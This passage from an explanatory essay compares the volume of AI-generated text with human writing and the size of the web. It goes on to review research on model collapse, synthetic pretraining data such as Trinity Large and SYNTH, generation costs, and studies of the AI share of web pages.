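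Neither number for human writing can be right as a yearly total. Fifty trillion words a year is about 17 words per person per day, and messages on Meta's apps alone came to four times that total in 2020. Two hundred thousand trillion words a year is about 66,000 per person per day, which would take each person more than 27 hours of typing a day. The AI number that GPTProto reads from the chart is far too low. A company generating 10 trillion tokens a day, as Altman supposed in December 2025, would write 100 trillion words in under two weeks.

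ARK's conclusion may still be correct. Messages, email and uploaded text add up to between 2.9 and 3.8 trillion tokens a day. Late in 2025, Google and China together were processing about 143 trillion tokens a day. Even if only 4% of those were output, they generated almost 6 trillion a day. By the end of that year, AI was very likely generating more text than all the human writing that anyone has counted. This is less certain for 2025 as a whole, because Google's total in May was well under half of its October level.

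The answer changes if each person writes 3,000 words a day, as Thompson assumes. Humanity would then write about 31 trillion tokens a day. For AI to match that in late 2025, 22% of Google's and China's combined tokens would have had to be output. By mid-2026, with OpenAI's API included, 5% would have been enough.

### Generated text and published text

Most of what AI generates never reaches the public internet. The search marketing firm Graphite used three AI detectors to check a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), 35.9% of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

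Over much of that period, the number of tokens Google processed rose almost sevenfold, so the extra output must have gone mostly to other uses, such as answers to individual users, program code and agents' working notes. If 11% of the tokens processed are output, AI generates 69 trillion tokens a day. Even if it now adds as much text to the internet as people do, or 0.5 to 1.4 trillion tokens a day, that would be only about 1 to 2% of its output.

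Graphite's estimate of half is rough. It counts articles rather than words and leaves out anything shorter than 100 words, which excludes most comments and social media posts. Many articles also mix human and AI text, which Axios notes makes them messy to count.

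## Whether AI output can serve as training data

If AI companies generate this much text, they might be able to train their next models on it. Villalobos and colleagues raised the idea in 2024, using Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, which they called "not far from" their estimate of the high-quality words in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. They wanted new sources because training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, training would use up the available human text between 2026 and 2032.

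### The stock of text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens and that 10 to 40% of web text, not counting duplicates, is good enough for training. That leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens. OpenAI's output of 36.5 trillion words in a year is about 46 trillion tokens, which is close to the high estimate and about 3.5 times the low one.

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate of the text on the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, on the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of text a page and 4 bytes a token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for error in each input gives a median of 510 trillion, with a very wide interval, mainly because the page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Their estimate for the whole web instead adds up yearly uploads and includes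 closed platforms such as Facebook. They also give an "effective" stock, which leaves out poor text but counts good text more than once, because models can train on it several times.

| Stock of human text, 2024 | Tokens | Interval | Days for Google to generate as much, at output shares of 4%, 11% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion (95%) | 30, 11, 5 |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion (90%) | 70, 25, 11 |
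| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion (95%) | 119, 43, 19 |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion (95%) | 724, 263, 116 |

The last column uses the 107 trillion tokens a day that Google processed in May 2026. If 11% of them were output, Google alone would take 43 days to generate as much text as the indexed web contains, with a range of 11 to 178 days because the web's size is uncertain. At the same share, all the AI output counted for mid-2026 would be about 69 trillion tokens a day, which would match the indexed web in about a week.

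The blog Educating Silicon independently guessed in 2024 that the web held 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which falls within the 51 to 204 trillion tokens that make up 10 to 40% of the indexed web. The volume argument therefore seems sound, and Google's output has made it much stronger since 2024. But it rests on the assumption that companies could usefully train on every generated token.

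### How much of the output is usable

A company can train only on text that it has kept and may use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally promised paying API customers not to train on their data by default, while consumer chatbots usually allow training unless the user turns it off. Under those terms, Google would lose at least the 27 trillion tokens a day that came through its API in May 2026, a quarter of its total, and OpenAI would lose all 22 trillion from its API. Training may still violate users' privacy where the terms of service allow it. Villalobos and colleagues call training on private messages a grave violation of privacy, because people wrote them without expecting that use, and much of what people tell a chatbot is just as private.

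A lot of the remaining text repeats something. A search summary restates pages that Google has already crawled, and a million students who ask about photosynthesis will get similar answers. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition with gzip, a file compression program that shrinks a text more when its patterns recur. It compared human and AI continuations of the same passages, all between 466 and 489 words long, and found that the AI versions compressed further on average. Beyond about 20 sentences, AI text became steadily more compressible as it got longer, while human text leveled off. The gap was smaller in social media posts. The models were versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, so newer ones may differ.

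*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) reports a similar result. Text from 18 models carried 0.57 to 0.62 bits of information per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for speech. This evidence is weaker because the models all answered about 1,070 prompts that began "Write an essay about", while the human texts came from many genres. The method also gave entropies below zero, which is impossible, at the highest randomness setting.

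Repeated text can still be useful for training. FineWeb is a set of 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, and according to Educating Silicon, removing all its duplicates would shrink it by about 75%. It still contains many of them because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse.

Errors are a bigger problem, since a model that trains on its own mistakes will tend to repeat them. In some fields a program can catch errors by running code against tests or checking every step of a formal proof. Villalobos and colleagues saw the most promise for synthetic data in such fields. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with the rules determining the winner, and AlphaGeometry trained purely on synthetic geometry problems. No comparable test exists for an essay or for advice about a divorce. A user's thanks doesn't show that the chatbot's answer was correct,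 because the user may not have noticed a mistake.

Even correct AI output may add no new information to training data. For example, when a model answers a history question from memory, every true fact in the answer was already in its training data. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point to Axios, asking what will fuel future models if people stop creating knowledge independently of them.

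New information can come from two sources, the user and checks on the model's output. A user might paste in a lab report or an error message, or point out that a law has changed. This text counts as input, so a count of generated tokens leaves out the part of a conversation most likely to be new. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a proof and a checker accepts exactly one, learning which one passed supplies about 10 bits of information (2 to the power of 10 is about 1,000). That is very little compared with the length of the proof, but it may be exactly the information the model lacked.

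### Model collapse

In 2024 most of the worry about synthetic data concerned model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces it mainly to sampling. If a phrase occurs once in a million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears. If it doesn't appear, a second model trained only on those sentences won't learn it. Rare content disappears first, and after enough generations of models the output covers a narrow range that barely resembles the original text. Limits on what a model can represent and imperfect training methods add errors too.

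To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a replacement set of equal size, 64 tokens at a time, to train the next model, and each later model did the same. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations were trained without any real articles, the researchers reported a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the originals.

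Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old and does not replace it. They trained a series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. If each model's stories replaced the previous set, prediction error rose with every round. If the new stories joined the old ones, error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment contained no human writing at all.)

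They also proved the result for linear regression, where the mathematics can be worked out in full. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. With accumulation, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data and adds error proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many terms are added. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. Adding more data is therefore not enough to limit the error, and the original data has to be kept.

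This reply shows that the damage can be limited, but not that synthetic data helps. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. These experiments also trained models on whatever the previous model wrote, whereas a company can choose what to generate and what to keep.

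### Synthetic data made on purpose

The largest documented case of training on AI output is Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, such as pages turned into questions and answers. Another 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. Trinity Large trained on a total of 17 trillion synthetic and human tokens. If 11% of the tokens Google processes are output, Google generates 8 trillion tokens in about 16 hours. The report shows that synthetic text can be produced on this scale, but not how much it helped, because the report does not compare Trinity Large with a version trained without synthetic text.

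In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit by training more than 1,000 smaller models, with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone, at least in longer training runs. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster, and those trained only on model-written textbooks did clearly worse, much as the collapse research had predicted. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%. But the ordinary text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad pages, and a good filter might have achieved the same.

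Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared synthetic text with a harder baseline, a filtered set of web pages called DCLM. Models trained on DCLM averaged 13.8 points on 12 benchmarks. When half the data was web pages rewritten as math problems, the average was 15.3, and the best version, with pages rewritten as tables, reached 17.2. Scores peaked when 60 to 80% of the data was synthetic, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The gap may exist because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary human writing, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which resemble text rewritten as questions and answers. On two benchmarks of everyday common sense, models trained with the synthetic text scored lower than those trained on DCLM.

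Neither study found that the best models write the best training data. Kang and colleagues got no better results with text from a 70-billion-parameter model than with text from an 8-billion-parameter one. In Niklaus and colleagues' main comparison, text from a 1-billion-parameter model gave better results than text from a 27-billion-parameter one. Variety in the text seems to matter more. Qwen 3, a small model, followed the instructions for math problems every time in a sample of 1,000, but in a larger sample it began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. SmolLM2, another small model, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its text performed better. If a small model can write good training data, the companies with the most chatbot traffic have less of an advantage than their token counts suggest.

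*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, entirely replaces ordinary web text with SYNTH, a set of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The source passages came to about 80 million tokens, so the text expanded about a thousandfold. For arithmetic, a program changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculated the answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. It did much worse than a comparable commercial model on tests of broad web knowledge. This would be expected if the expansion gave the model more ways to learn the same facts without adding many new ones.

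The result also depends on the test. Niklaus and colleagues got 10.0 points from a 2025 release of SYNTH, compared with 13.8 from DCLM. SYNTH is full of questions, answers and worked reasoning, which helps on tests that use the same format. The PleIAs team had to give its web-trained models extra training before they could answer multiple-choice questions.

Chat logs lack most of what makes these datasets useful for training. Developers who build a synthetic dataset choose its source pages, topics and formats, and can vary them. For example, a fifth of the questions in SYNTH call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models do not learn to answer everything with confidence. The mix in a chat log depends on what people happened to ask, and an answer may make no sense without the file the user attached.

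Generating text specifically for training is also cheap. At the 60 cents per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini in 2024, 10 trillion tokens would cost $6 million, plus $1.5 million for input if the source pages were equally long. At $10 per million, the output would cost $100 million. Running a small model on rented chips costs far less. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of computing on H100 chips, so 10 trillion would take roughly 300,000 hours, or $750,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

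Paying people to write on this scale would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cost tens of billions. A company that can buy synthetic text for a few million dollars has little reason to search chat logs just for volume. The logs are more valuable for what users reveal about their needs and the model's mistakes.

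### AI text in the next web crawl

AI output can also enter training data without anyone planning it, when a company collects web pages that a model wrote. Graphite's first study, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, covered 65,000 web addresses with publication dates from January 2020 to May 2025. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector, Surfer, classified no more than half of it as human writing. AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly equal, which agrees with Graphite's 2026 update.

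Surfer mislabeled 4.2% of human articles as AI and 0.6% of AI articles as human. If those rates hold generally, a measured AI share of 50% means a true share of about 48%, so detector error alone would change the result only slightly. But Graphite measured the 0.6% rate on articles it had generated with GPT-4o, and Surfer may miss more text that other models wrote or that a person edited. The sample, however, is biased toward AI articles, because some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl.

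Other studies find lower shares because they count different things. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive found about 35% of new websites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Pew's sample mixes old pages with new ones, so its figure is closer to the AI share of all existing pages, while Graphite's is the share of newly published ones.

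For training, the total stock of pages matters more than the flow of new ones, since developers can use both old and new pages. If Pew's 10% applied to the whole indexed web and AI pages were of average length, the web would hold about 51 trillion tokens of AI text, or around four days of Google's output at an 11% share. Training on today's web is therefore much closer to the accumulation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied than to replacement.

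Search engines may also be slowing the growth of AI text. Graphite found that humans wrote 86% of the articles that rank in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite. Graphite suspects that the AI share of new articles stopped rising because publishers noticed that AI articles perform poorly in search.
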